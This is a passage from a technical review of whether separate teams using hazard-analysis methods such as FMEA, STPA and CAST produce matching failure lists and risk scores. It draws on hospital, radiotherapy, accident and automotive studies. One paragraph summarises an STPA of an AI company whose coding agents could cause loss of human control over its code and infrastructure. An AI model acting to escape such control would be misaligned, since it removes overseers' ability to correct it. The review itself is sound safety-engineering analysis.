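The teams went on to name causes and recommend actions. The counts come from Westgard.

| Output | First team | Second team | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 23% |
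| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 16% |

A hospital that did everything the first team recommended would leave 30 of the second team's 39 recommendations undone.

The first team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the second's to 4,518, or about 23 and 90 per failure. Because each number is the product of three scores, scoring about 57% higher on each scale would produce this gap. The teams at the ammonia store ranked some accidents alike despite very different estimates, but the hospital teams also differed in their priorities. Westgard reports no agreement on the top five failures.

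If that means the two top fives had nothing in common, it is weaker evidence than it seems. Two teams that each list 50 failures, 17 of them shared, and rank them at random will have no failure in common in their top fives about 84% of the time. So the teams' top priorities matched no better than chance, but mostly because the teams had listed different failures.

All these figures come from one pair of teams, so they can't show whether 17 shared failures is typical. Repeats are rare partly because each analysis takes so much staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate by the same researchers that an average healthcare FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 person-hours.

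### Failures that neither team listed

In the 2012 follow-up, Shebl and colleagues checked 22 incidents against the teams' lists and found that the teams had foreseen 13 of them (59%). The trust's database held 52 reports involving the two drugs, but the researchers excluded those outside the scope of the FMEAs, such as incidents with children or dialysis patients. The teams had missed the seven omitted doses and two cases in which the prescriber wrote the wrong route on the drug chart.

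Both teams missed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, even though their combined list of 83 failures was two-thirds longer than either team's own. Comparing the two worksheets would have revealed many disagreements to investigate, but none would have pointed to omitted doses. Because teams can miss the same failures for shared reasons, any estimate of what both missed will be too low if it assumes that they miss things independently. One of the three consultants who reviewed the results noticed that the teams had also left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

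The way an FMEA prompts its team may partly explain this. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "no" to "the nurse gives the dose" points the team directly to an omitted dose. An FMEA team asks how a step can fail, and may picture someone doing the step badly and overlook that it might not be done at all.

A somewhat similar pattern appears in an English cancer centre's analysis of lung radiotherapy. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a seven-person team that listed 36 failures, and they compare the list with 38 incidents that staff reported over two years. The list covered 25 of the incidents, or 66%. The 13 it did not cover were:

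- six delays;
- three problems with appointment times;
- two occasions when staff did not take a weekly image that was due;
- one patient whom nobody had told about a change in the aim of the treatment;
- one technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Most of these were things that happened late or not at all. The team may have considered delays outside a radiation risk assessment, in which case the difference is one of scope. The technical fault produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver. The team had listed a planner producing such a plan, so a looser matching rule would have counted the fault as foreseen.

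With 22 and 38 incidents, neither percentage is precise. The hospital teams' true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Incident databases also miss events. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system caught about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records, and another study in which staff reported only 1% of prescribing errors. An omitted dose may leave a gap on the drug chart that the next nurse can see, so staff may report it more readily than a wrong calculation. Omitted doses might then be the most reported failure without being the most common, though they would still be a real failure that both teams missed.

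Shebl and colleagues suggest that FMEA teams consult incident reports and audits as well as their own experience. Gilmore and Rowbottom did so afterwards and added four failures to their list. This is sensible, but a team that has used incident reports to write its list cannot use the same incidents to test it.

### Radiotherapy centres that made their own lists

Radiotherapy has more repeated FMEAs than most fields, partly because a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended the method in 2016. Few of these repeats follow the hospital study's design, in which each team starts from scratch and researchers count the failures the teams have in common.

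The closest study is a conference abstract, *Applying Failure Modes and Effects Analysis to a Risk‐Based Quality Management* (Teixeira, de Almeida and Huq, 2015). It covers three Brazilian centres that offer stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims precise beams of radiation at a small target. A separate team at each centre mapped the process and scored the steps in treatment planning with the same recommended scales. The researchers flagged every step with an RPN of at least 100 or a severity of at least 7.

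| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with RPN of 100 or more | 6 | 59 | 45 |
| Steps with severity of 7 or more | 24 | 21 | 25 |

One centre has about a tenth as many urgent problems as another when judged by RPN, but all three have about the same number when judged by severity. The similar severity totals aren't evidence of better agreement than the hospital study found, because Teixeira and colleagues report that the scores belonged to different steps and failures at each centre. They attribute the differences to the staff's skill and the centres' technology. If they are right, part of the RPN gap reflects real differences between the centres, since an equally severe failure can happen more often, or be harder to spot, where staff have less experience or fewer checks.

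*Standardization of radiation therapy quality control system through mutual quality control* pools the results of several institutions. Together they found 60 failures across 14 processes, but each found 12 on average, a fifth of the total, and one found only 4. An institution that considered only some of the processes would have found a larger share of the failures in those processes than of the total.

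Comparing FMEAs that departments have published separately is harder still. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, collected 62 studies and had hoped to compare their results, but found minimal overlap. They extracted 579 high-risk failures from the patient's path through treatment, of which about 317 were distinct. The most common were errors in the dose prescription, which appeared 25 times, and errors in outlining the tumour or organs, which appeared 21 times.

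A department did not necessarily overlook a failure that appears only in other departments' lists. The studies covered different machines and used different thresholds for "high risk", and some published only a selection of their failures. The level of detail also varied. Among the review's radiosurgery FMEAs that report a total for a single site, the number of failures ranges from 99 to 409. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing RPNs across sites, because the likelihood of a failure and the chance of catching it depend on how each site works.

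### One list, scored separately

Other radiotherapy studies give every centre the same list of failures, so they mainly test whether centres agree on priorities. The hospital study could barely test this, because its teams had only 17 failures in common.

*A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues, 2021) covers two cancer centres, in Detroit and Boston, that use the same model of whole-body irradiation machine. Staff from both centres drew up a joint list of 87 failures. Seven people in Detroit and six in Boston then scored the failures separately, and the researchers compared the 20 highest RPNs from each centre.

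Ahmed and colleagues report that the two sets of 20 had six failures in common, a Jaccard index of 18%. Their printed lists share seven, which makes it 21%. Two random draws of 20 from 87 would share between four and five on average. Agreement on priorities was therefore only slightly better than chance, even though the teams had the same list, machine and scoring scales. This result strengthens Shebl and colleagues' case, because different lists can't explain the disagreement.

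Consistency over time was much better. Detroit's physicists scored the list again about two years later, and 16 of their original top 20 stayed there, a Jaccard index of 67%. The Detroit and Boston physicists had shared only nine of their top 20, an index of 29%. This suggests that a group's priorities reflect something stable about the people or the place, not just noise in the scoring. Scores fell by an average of 33 points, from a mean of about 80, probably because the staff had grown more comfortable with the machine.

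Scores that are stable within one profession can still differ from those of colleagues in another. For the failure "program wrong treatment time", the Detroit physicists' scores gave an RPN of 420 and the Detroit therapists' gave 12.5. The therapists program the time, so they may know how rarely it goes wrong, or they may be too confident. Ahmed and colleagues had no data that could settle which.

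Discussion brings analysts' scores closer together but does not remove all disagreement. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) describes nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario who met about once a month for three years. They scored a shared list of failures separately, discussed the items on which they differed most, and could then revise their scores. Rewriting vague entries as concrete scenarios reduced the spread. The physicists still disagreed on some scores, most of all on how easily staff would detect each failure, which depends on local equipment and checks.

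Their shared list also grew after the first round of scoring. The physicists, who came from nine centres, started with 46 failures from their own experience and cut them to 37 by removing duplicates. They then read the literature, revised the list to include concerns they had missed, and ended with 63, though some of the growth may come from splitting entries.

The group then had to turn nine sets of scores into one set of priorities. It compared the RPN method with "action priority", a lookup table from the car industry that gives most weight to severity. With average scores, the RPN method rated 24 failures as high-risk and action priority rated 8. With the highest scores anyone had given, the counts were 30 and 38. Rangel and colleagues conclude that action priority seemed less affected by variation in scoring, but this is hard to reconcile with its count rising from 8 to 38.

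### How much of the difference is real?

In every study here that compares sites, the teams worked in different places, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the sites. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability*, for example, covers a government hospital and a non-governmental one. The team at hospital A listed 378 potential failures and judged 18 of them unacceptable, while the team at hospital B listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. We can't tell from the totals whether one team was more thorough and the other stricter, or whether hospital B had more serious problems.

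Detroit and Boston ran much more similar services, but Ahmed and colleagues still attribute most of the difference in priorities to the way each centre worked. One convincing example is a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time, which ranked first in Boston and fourteenth in Detroit. Detroit was more likely to notice the error because staff there double-check the manual calculation and measure the dose on every patient. The instructions told scorers to assume that no specific quality controls were in place, but some seem to have counted these checks anyway.

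Another ranking fits that explanation badly. When staff measure the dose on a patient, they do so during part of the treatment and must then subtract that part from the remaining time. Forgetting to subtract it ranked second in Boston and did not make Detroit's top 20. Yet Detroit has more opportunities to make this error, because it takes the measurement on every patient and Boston had stopped taking it by the time the paper appeared. Boston's staff may have scored the failure while they were still taking measurements, or Detroit's routine may have made the mistake seem less likely.

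A rough calculation indicates how much site differences could explain in the antibiotic study. Each team listed 33 failures that the other did not. If a third of these, 11 on each side, could happen only at that team's own hospital, excluding them would leave 17 shared failures out of 61. The Jaccard index would rise from 20% to 28%, so most of the disagreement would remain. A third seems generous, since the two hospitals belonged to one trust and followed the same main steps.

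Two teams at the same hospital would give a cleaner test. Teams that do work separately often merge their results before publishing. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* (Haroon, Lau and colleagues, 2022), a team in Singapore and a team in London each analysed how patients move from in-clinic to home dialysis. The London hospital had decades of experience with home dialysis, and the Singapore hospital was about to start offering it. The teams then met by video to agree on joint scores, and the paper presents a single list of 59 possible failures. This was sensible for a hospital planning a new service, but comparing the two separate lists would also have shown which failures the newcomers could foresee and which took years of experience to learn.

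## STPA and related methods: what the reliability tests measured

Researchers have at least a few pairs of worksheets for checking whether FMEA teams agree. For STPA, as of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which separate teams each carried out a full analysis of the same system and someone counted the entries they shared. Researchers have instead tested whether one analyst gets the same STPA results twice, and whether several analysts agree when they apply a related method to an accident that has already happened. How far those results apply to separate teams doing STPA depends on how much each step leaves to the analyst.

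### Where two analyses can diverge

Analysts first choose which losses to count and where to draw the system's boundary. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic company that develops advanced AI and lets its own coding agents change its software. They drew the boundary around the company and defined six losses, then concentrated on loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They treat loss of life as a loss at the higher level of society and keep to the company's point of view. A government team could just as reasonably start from deaths and draw the boundary around the whole country, and its list would have little in common with theirs.

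The same thing could happen with the delivery robot. The company that runs it might list only injury to a pedestrian as a loss. A team from the city might also list a blocked pavement, and so find hazards that the company's team had no reason to look for, such as the robot stopping on the ramp that wheelchair users need to cross the road.

Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which in their view make such judgements open to audit but don't remove them. An auditor can quickly check whether a diagram includes the remote operator, but only if the auditor thinks to look for her.

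Analysts can draw very different control structures even when the losses are settled. In an exercise in *STPA Tutorial, Part 2* (2016), from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), trainers hand out several control structures for one railway crossing after the boundary, accidents and hazards have been fixed, and ask the group to discuss the differences. A single team's design can also change during the work. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes engineers preparing for a competition between vehicles that coordinate with each other. Their system's architecture changed several times while they were drawing the control structure, so they would have analysed a different system if they had stopped earlier.

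Teams also choose how much detail to include in the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version that also models the finer functions of a machine-learning component and the process by which engineers develop it. The larger diagram has more control actions, so it yields more unsafe control actions, scenarios and safety requirements, but the analysis takes longer. Two teams that choose different levels of detail will produce lists of different lengths even if neither overlooks anything at its own level.

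Teams that share a diagram have less freedom when they search for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, breaks each unsafe control action into a controller, a type, a control action and a context. The diagram supplies the controller and the action, and the method supplies the four types, so the analyst has to come up with only the context. Contexts can still vary a lot because people imagine different worst cases, and the handbook's definition, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes, refers to a "worst-case environment". When considering how braking could do harm, one team may think of a cyclist riding close behind the robot, and another of the robot stopping on tram tracks.

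Identifying loss scenarios is the most open-ended step in STPA. Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, quotes a complaint that the search for unsafe control actions works well but the scenario step "feels ad-hoc". The engineers in *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* found this step the hardest. They concluded that its completeness depends on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism already made of other methods.

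Thomas uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of such a scenario. During descent, the probe's legs unfolded as planned, sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, and the computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Most STPA teams would probably write down "computer shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air". Working out that unfolding legs could look like a touchdown takes someone who knows about both the legs and the software.

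Thomas's remedy is to make analysts cover four classes of scenario for every unsafe control action. For "the planner does not brake while a person is in the robot's path", the classes would be:

- the planner receives a correct report of the person and still does not brake;
- the report is missing, late or wrong;
- the planner sends the brake command, but it does not reach the brakes;
- the brakes receive the command, but the robot does not slow down, perhaps because the pavement is icy.

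Two teams that use this scheme will agree on the classes almost automatically, because the method specifies them. They can still differ on the causes within each class, and the causes are what an engineer would act on. For a quick analysis, Thomas suggests asking experts on the system for the causes, so the answers will depend on which experts the team asks.

Thomas lists improved consistency and less dependence on the individual analyst among the scheme's advantages, but gives no comparison between teams to support this. In the slides, Thomas also lists 14 applications and says that every one revealed critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is evidence that the earlier lists were incomplete, but it is weaker evidence for the scheme, because repeating the old process might have found some of those scenarios too.

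### What one missing controller removes

Suppose team A includes the robot's remote operator in its control structure and team B leaves her out, perhaps because the planner does the driving. The operator has two control actions (stopping a robot and releasing it), and the planner has three (steering, driving and braking). For each control action, both teams write one unsafe control action of each of the four types, and they write three scenarios for each unsafe control action.

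Both teams drew the planner, and they agree fairly well on it. They identify the same context for 9 of the 12 unsafe control actions and share two of the three scenarios under each of those nine.

| Step | Team A | Team B | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Control actions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe control actions | 20 | 12 | 9 | 0.39 |
| Loss scenarios | 60 | 36 | 18 | 0.23 |

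If both teams had left the operator out, the last two figures would have been 0.60 and 0.33. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences of opinion about the planner, and one team's omission of the operator increases it considerably.

Team B has none of the 24 scenarios that come from the operator's actions. In one, she fails to stop a robot because she is watching another. In another, she releases a robot while a child is still in front of it because her video is two seconds late. The obvious mitigation for the first is to limit the number of robots per operator, but nothing in team B's worksheet would lead an engineer to it. Team B may have missed more than 24 scenarios, since the operator could also be involved in scenarios about the planner, such as one where it ignores her command to stop.

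These figures apply to a team that never revises its diagram. In practice, an analyst writing about a planner that fails to brake may well ask who else could stop the robot, and then add the operator to the diagram.

### The same analyst, twice

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of STPA itself and two other methods for analysing whole work systems. In EAST-BL (the "broken links" version of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), analysts map tasks, people and information as networks and consider what happens when a link between them fails. In Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), analysts identify risks in individual tasks and then emergent risks, which arise when those risks interact.

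Three groups of participants applied the methods on two separate occasions. The researchers measured intra-analyst agreement and tested validity against an expert analysis. Agreement and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between methods. Participants identified the most risks with STPA.

Weak to moderate means a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.5, an analyst who listed 20 risks each time would have repeated at least 10 of them, or about 13 if there were 60 candidate risks in all.

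Neither measure compares one participant's analysis with another's, so we can't tell from the study how far two teams would agree. The comparison with the expert comes closest, because the expert is also an analyst. But MCC is a correlation coefficient, and two participants who each have a correlation of *r* with the expert can in principle have any correlation with each other from 2*r*² − 1 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 1, and the two may have found the same half of the expert's risks or opposite halves.

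The intra-analyst result is still discouraging, because if one analyst's list changes a lot between two sessions, the lists of two analysts with different knowledge will probably differ at least as much.

Related studies leave the same gap. In *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) also measured each analyst's consistency across repeated analyses and agreement with a "gold standard", and again found weak to moderate results. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individuals' results matched an expert analysis poorly, but that pooling them improved the match.

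McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, had four analysts assess a hypothetical workplace, each with a different method. One method was FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, which examines how ordinary variation in everyday work can combine into a hazard. The STPA analyst's results came closest to a benchmark analysis, with the highest hit rate and MCC. Because only one analyst used each method, we can't tell whether this was due to STPA or to the analyst.

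### Attempts to show that STPA is repeatable

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a practical interest in the question because it may have to judge STPAs that power companies submit. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes six seminars and four workshops in which about 60 NRC staff learned the method. One of the report's principal findings is that a small team of people with diverse, complementary backgrounds can achieve consistent results.

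This is weak evidence for agreement between teams. The project used teaching, group exercises and opinion surveys to see whether staff could learn STPA and would find it useful. The lead investigator also co-wrote the handbook. The staff were less confident, writing that the quality of a safety analysis depends on the competence of the people who perform it and that the agency had no criteria for judging that competence.

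The regulator also wanted to be able to check an applicant's STPA by carrying out its own. The result would be hard to interpret without knowing how much two competent teams normally differ. If the regulator's team found 15 unsafe control actions that the applicant had missed, the applicant might have been careless, or any second team might have found that many.

Diemert and Weber are more cautious about their own extension of STPA, for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. They argue that a standard starting diagram and a list of points to consider should make the method more repeatable, but acknowledge that nobody has formally assessed this and that different analysts might produce "widely different results".

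They suggest a controlled trial in which one group uses ordinary STPA and another uses the extension. The trial would compare the number of unsafe control actions and scenarios, the complexity of the control structures and the effort involved. It could also measure agreement if several teams worked separately in each group and the researchers matched their entries. Counts alone would not measure agreement, since two teams can each list 40 unsafe control actions and share very few.

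Language models have produced repeated STPAs of the same system, as with the tool Tetteh and colleagues describe, but those analyses don't show how closely human teams agree. The closest evidence on agreement between human analysts comes from accident analysis.

### Ten practitioners and one crash

CAST, short for causal analysis based on systems theory, is STPA's counterpart for accidents. It uses the same kind of control structure, but analysts start from what happened and ask which controls or feedback failed. Both methods are based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP, so researchers often call CAST "STAMP-CAST". *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compares CAST with AcciMap, in which analysts sort causes into levels and draw links between them, and with AcciNet, a newer method built around a network of tasks.

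The accident was the 2018 Uber collision in Arizona. All 30 practitioners were trained in each method, practised for half an hour per method on the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then had an hour per method to analyse the Uber crash. They worked alone. To compare participants, the researchers used the second-session analyses of ten who had several years' experience.

Each method had two tasks, and the researchers supplied most of the material. The table gives median hit rates and MCC values between analysts, and its last row gives the mean MCC within analysts.

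| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied causes | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| Supplied framework | 8 system levels | Control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms | Network of 19 tasks |
| First task | Place each cause on a level | Attach each cause to a mechanism | Attach each cause to a task |
| Hit rate, first task | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Second task | Draw links between causes | Classify each control or feedback failure | Classify each cause |
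| Hit rate, second task | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Hit rate, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| MCC between analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| MCC within analysts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A typical pair of analysts attached about 10 of the 17 causes to the same part of the control structure. Random choices among 14 mechanisms would match for only about one cause, so chance does not explain the agreement. But none of the methods reached the hit rate of 0.80 that the researchers regard as acceptable. The hit rate for attaching causes in STAMP-CAST exceeded 0.80 in only 14 of the 90 comparisons, and the rate for classifying them did so in only three.

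STAMP-CAST and AcciMap users were nearly level at placing causes, so STAMP-CAST did better mainly because of the second task. In that task, AcciMap users had to decide which of 37 causes influenced which others, with very little to constrain them, while STAMP-CAST users chose from a list of failure types. The researchers suggest that STAMP-CAST's supplied control structure and simple classification scheme may explain its lead. Supplying a diagram can't be the whole explanation, because AcciNet users also received a finished network and agreed less than STAMP-CAST users did.

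STAMP-CAST analysts agreed with one another slightly more than they agreed with their own earlier analyses, probably because of the study's design. The within-analyst test compared each analyst's first attempt with a second one made after more training, so anyone who learned something in between would look inconsistent. The between-analyst test used only second attempts, by a more experienced group. A low within-analyst score therefore doesn't set a strict upper limit on agreement between analysts.

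### Why supplying the causes raises agreement

The participants did not have to find the causes or decide where the system ended, who its controllers were, or how finely to divide it. In the robot example, the choice of controllers alone lowered the overlap in unsafe control actions from 0.60 to 0.39. STAMP-CAST users in the Uber study could not differ on that choice. According to the paper, the results would have been worse if participants had developed their own control structures and task networks.

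Some features of the study may have lowered agreement. Only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high before the training, and an hour is short. Experts working in teams over several weeks might classify causes more consistently. On balance, the design probably still inflates agreement, because it removes the most open-ended parts of the work.

Even the favorable hit rates are modest when converted to the Jaccard index, the measure used for HAZOP and FMEA. When two lists are equally long, a hit rate of *h* corresponds to a Jaccard index of *h*/(2 − *h*). STAMP-CAST's 0.57 becomes 0.40, and the other two methods' 0.42 becomes 0.27. Both are close to the overlap of 0.28 to 0.35 between the two reviews of the refinery's coking unit, although the refinery teams had to find their own causes.

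*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises two smaller studies in which accident analysts did more of the work themselves. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The causes identified by different analysts overlapped by 65% with STAMP-CAST and 38% with AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. With only four analyses, each percentage rests on very few comparisons, so one unusual analyst could have changed it substantially. Still, STAMP-CAST did better in both this study and the Uber study.

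The 65% measures whether analysts name the same causes, while the Uber study's hit rate of 57% measures whether they put the same causes in the same place and class. The lower Uber figure therefore does not show that supplying causes fails to help. An analyst who starts from an accident report has to do both steps. If the steps were independent, analysts using STAMP-CAST would find and classify about 0.65 × 0.57 = 37% of causes alike, and analysts using AcciMap about 0.38 × 0.42 = 16%. These figures are only illustrative, since they mix two accidents and two measures, but they give an idea of how much the supplied list could matter.

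Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three independent teams apply a four-level AcciMap in healthcare. The teams were more consistent about causes among the people and processes directly involved than about causes at the organisational level. The first, second and third teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes, respectively. Even if the second team had drawn all 15 of the first team's links, the Jaccard index for those two teams would have been only 0.48.

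STPA's control structures usually include managers and regulators as well as machines. If analysts agree least about organisational causes even after an accident, when investigators can interview staff and read memos, STPA teams may well differ most about the upper part of the diagram, where managers and regulators appear.

### What past accidents can tell us about future ones

Accident analysis with CAST and hazard analysis with STPA share some steps. In both, an analyst decides which controller has a given responsibility, what feedback it needs and what kind of failure would make it act unsafely. If trained practitioners often disagree about these decisions for a crash that investigators have documented in detail, we have little reason to expect much better agreement about a robot that has not been built yet.

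The comparison does not hold when analysts have to think of the hazard themselves. Analysts in the Uber study did not have to work out that an automated car might hit a pedestrian, but in an STPA of the delivery robot, someone has to think of the wheelchair user before there is anything to classify. Thomas makes a similar point about the Mars Polar Lander. The missing software rule, that the engines must not stop without an active landing signal, looks obvious once engineers have the scenario in front of them. The lander's safety assessment, which relied on methods for finding failures, did not identify it.

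However, agreement could be higher with STPA than in the accident studies. STPA analysts apply the same four prompts to every control action, while AcciMap users have no comparable set of prompts for drawing links. Two STPA teams working from the same diagram might therefore agree more about unsafe control actions than AcciMap users do about links, but nobody has measured this.

Analysts can also make mistakes when they already know what happened. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' use of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet with an expert accident analysis. They found moderate agreement for all three methods and judged it unsatisfactory. The expert analysis is also a judgement, so some of the mismatch may be due to the experts' errors.

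Past accidents also give a biased picture of how well analysts foresee hazards. If a team finds a hazard and an engineer removes it, that hazard causes no accident to investigate. Accidents come disproportionately from hazards that the original analysts missed, underestimated or accepted. Accident records can therefore help identify the kinds of hazard that persist despite analysis, but not the share of all hazards that analysts found.

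## Why severity and likelihood scores differ, and how that changes the mitigations

Two teams can both list the hazard "the robot does not brake for a person in its path" and still disagree about how serious it is. Most organisations can't treat every hazard thoroughly, so they use scores to decide which hazards to work on and how much effort to give each. A hazard that scores just below the cut-off for action may get no more attention than one the team never listed.

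### Why analysts rate the same hazard differently

A one-line entry leaves out most of what determines severity. From the same entry, one analyst may picture the delivery robot bumping an adult's shin at walking pace, while another pictures it knocking over an elderly man, who breaks his hip. Even analysts who picture the same fall can score it differently, if one scores the worst that could happen to the man and the other scores what usually happens.

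Shebl and colleagues saw signs of this in the antibiotic study. The FMEA teams mostly gave severities of 5 to 7 out of 10 to failures that staff had also reported as incidents, but the staff had recorded no harm or minor harm from those incidents. The researchers suggest the teams may have presumed the worst because, unlike the staff, they had not seen what happened to the patient. The teams' scores could still be right, since only 13 incidents matched their lists and a rare severe outcome could easily be absent from so few.

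Analysts also read scale labels differently. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, "exposure" describes how often a vehicle is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that this can mean either how many times the situation arises or what share of operating time it takes up. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar standard for farm machinery that defines exposure in both ways. Suppose a tractor crosses a railway line once per ten-hour working day, taking 20 seconds. An analyst could well call a daily event "frequent", the top class, E4. But the crossing takes up only 0.06% of the working time, which puts it in E1, three classes lower.

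Some analysts count factors that the scale excludes. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) describes an analysis that led to costly safety requirements, mostly because of high exposure ratings. It argues for considering how rarely the system malfunctions at high speed on city roads. Under ISO 26262, however, exposure is rated only for the driving situation, with the failure assumed, so an analyst who follows this advice is not rating exposure as the standard defines it.

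Scores also differ when analysts disagree about how well existing safeguards work. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls in software repositories from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls and were within one point on 29. They disagreed mainly where the documentation described a safeguard, such as a vulnerability scan, but the repository held no evidence that anyone enforced it. The robot company's manual might likewise tell the operator to watch every road crossing. An analyst who assumes the operator does this will score a missed pedestrian lower than one who has watched a shift and seen the operator miss crossings.

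Clearer definitions would reduce many of these differences, but they won't settle those that come from what experts value. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's replies about mental health. For severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation was 0.19, so less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The study attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, including different views of what an AI system should do.

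### What one point does to a risk priority number

Suppose the robot company acts on every failure with an RPN of 200 or more. An analyst gives "detector misses a pedestrian at dusk" a severity of 3, a probability of 8 and a detectability of 8. The RPN is 192, so the company does nothing. A colleague rates the severity 4 and gives the same other two scores. The RPN is then 256, so the company fits a lamp.

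The effect of one point depends on the other two scores, as an example from Shebl and colleagues shows.

| Severity × probability × detectability | RPN | RPN with one more point of severity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 × 8 | 192 | 256 |
| 8 × 3 × 8 | 192 | 216 |

Raising severity by one point increases the overall score by the product of the other two scores, which is 64 in the first row and 24 in the second. The two failures start with equal overall scores. After both severities rise by one point, the failure with a severity of 4 ranks well above the one with a severity of 9.

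Small differences in scores can produce a large difference in the RPN because the scores are multiplied. If one analyst scores a failure 2, 7 and 7 and another scores it 4, 9 and 9, they differ by only two points on each scale, but the second RPN (324) is more than three times the first (98).

Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores. The scores are ordinal, so they rank levels without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The ten severity levels could equally be numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, which would keep the same order. With the usual numbers, a failure scored 4 for severity and 8 and 8 on the other two scales has an RPN of 256, higher than the 192 for a failure scored 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. With squared severities, the second failure ranks higher, by 1,536 to 1,024.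 Both numberings express the same judgements, so the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

The RPN scale is also coarser than it looks. Shebl and colleagues cite Bowles, an engineering critic of the method, who notes that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different values, with none between 900 and 1,000. An RPN of 60 can arise in 24 ways. A company that looks only at the RPN will therefore treat a failure of the highest severity that staff are almost certain to catch (10 × 6 × 1) the same as a minor one that they often miss (2 × 5 × 6).

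The method still works for clear cases. A failure that scores 8 on all three scales ranks above one that scores 2 on all three, however the levels are numbered. The objection matters when one failure is more severe and the other is more likely or harder to detect, which is when a team most needs help choosing.

### From a rating to a test plan

Car engineers use a lookup table instead of an RPN. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), which is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. The table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Events below A get the label QM (quality management), and the standard adds no requirements for them.

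*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expresses the ASIL table as a sum of the severity, exposure and controllability scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals, and events with a zero on any scale, get no ASIL. So from ASIL A upwards, a one-step change on any scale moves the event by one class.

Adding the ratings is easier to defend than multiplying them, because when each step stands for a tenfold increase, adding the steps amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. At C1, at most 1% of people would fail to avoid the harm, and at C2, at most 10%. The farm-machinery standard's exposure classes also go up in tenfold steps of operating time. Severity has no comparable steps, because nobody has established that a fatal injury is ten times as bad as one the victim will probably survive. The objection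 to the RPN therefore still applies, but with less force.

*Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the standard's recommendations for testing software units. The table below combines them with the ASIL for an event that can kill (S3) in a situation that arises on almost every drive (E4).

| Controllability | People who can usually avoid the harm | ASIL | Fault injection test | Back-to-back test |
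|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| C2 | 90% or more | C | Recommended | Highly recommended |
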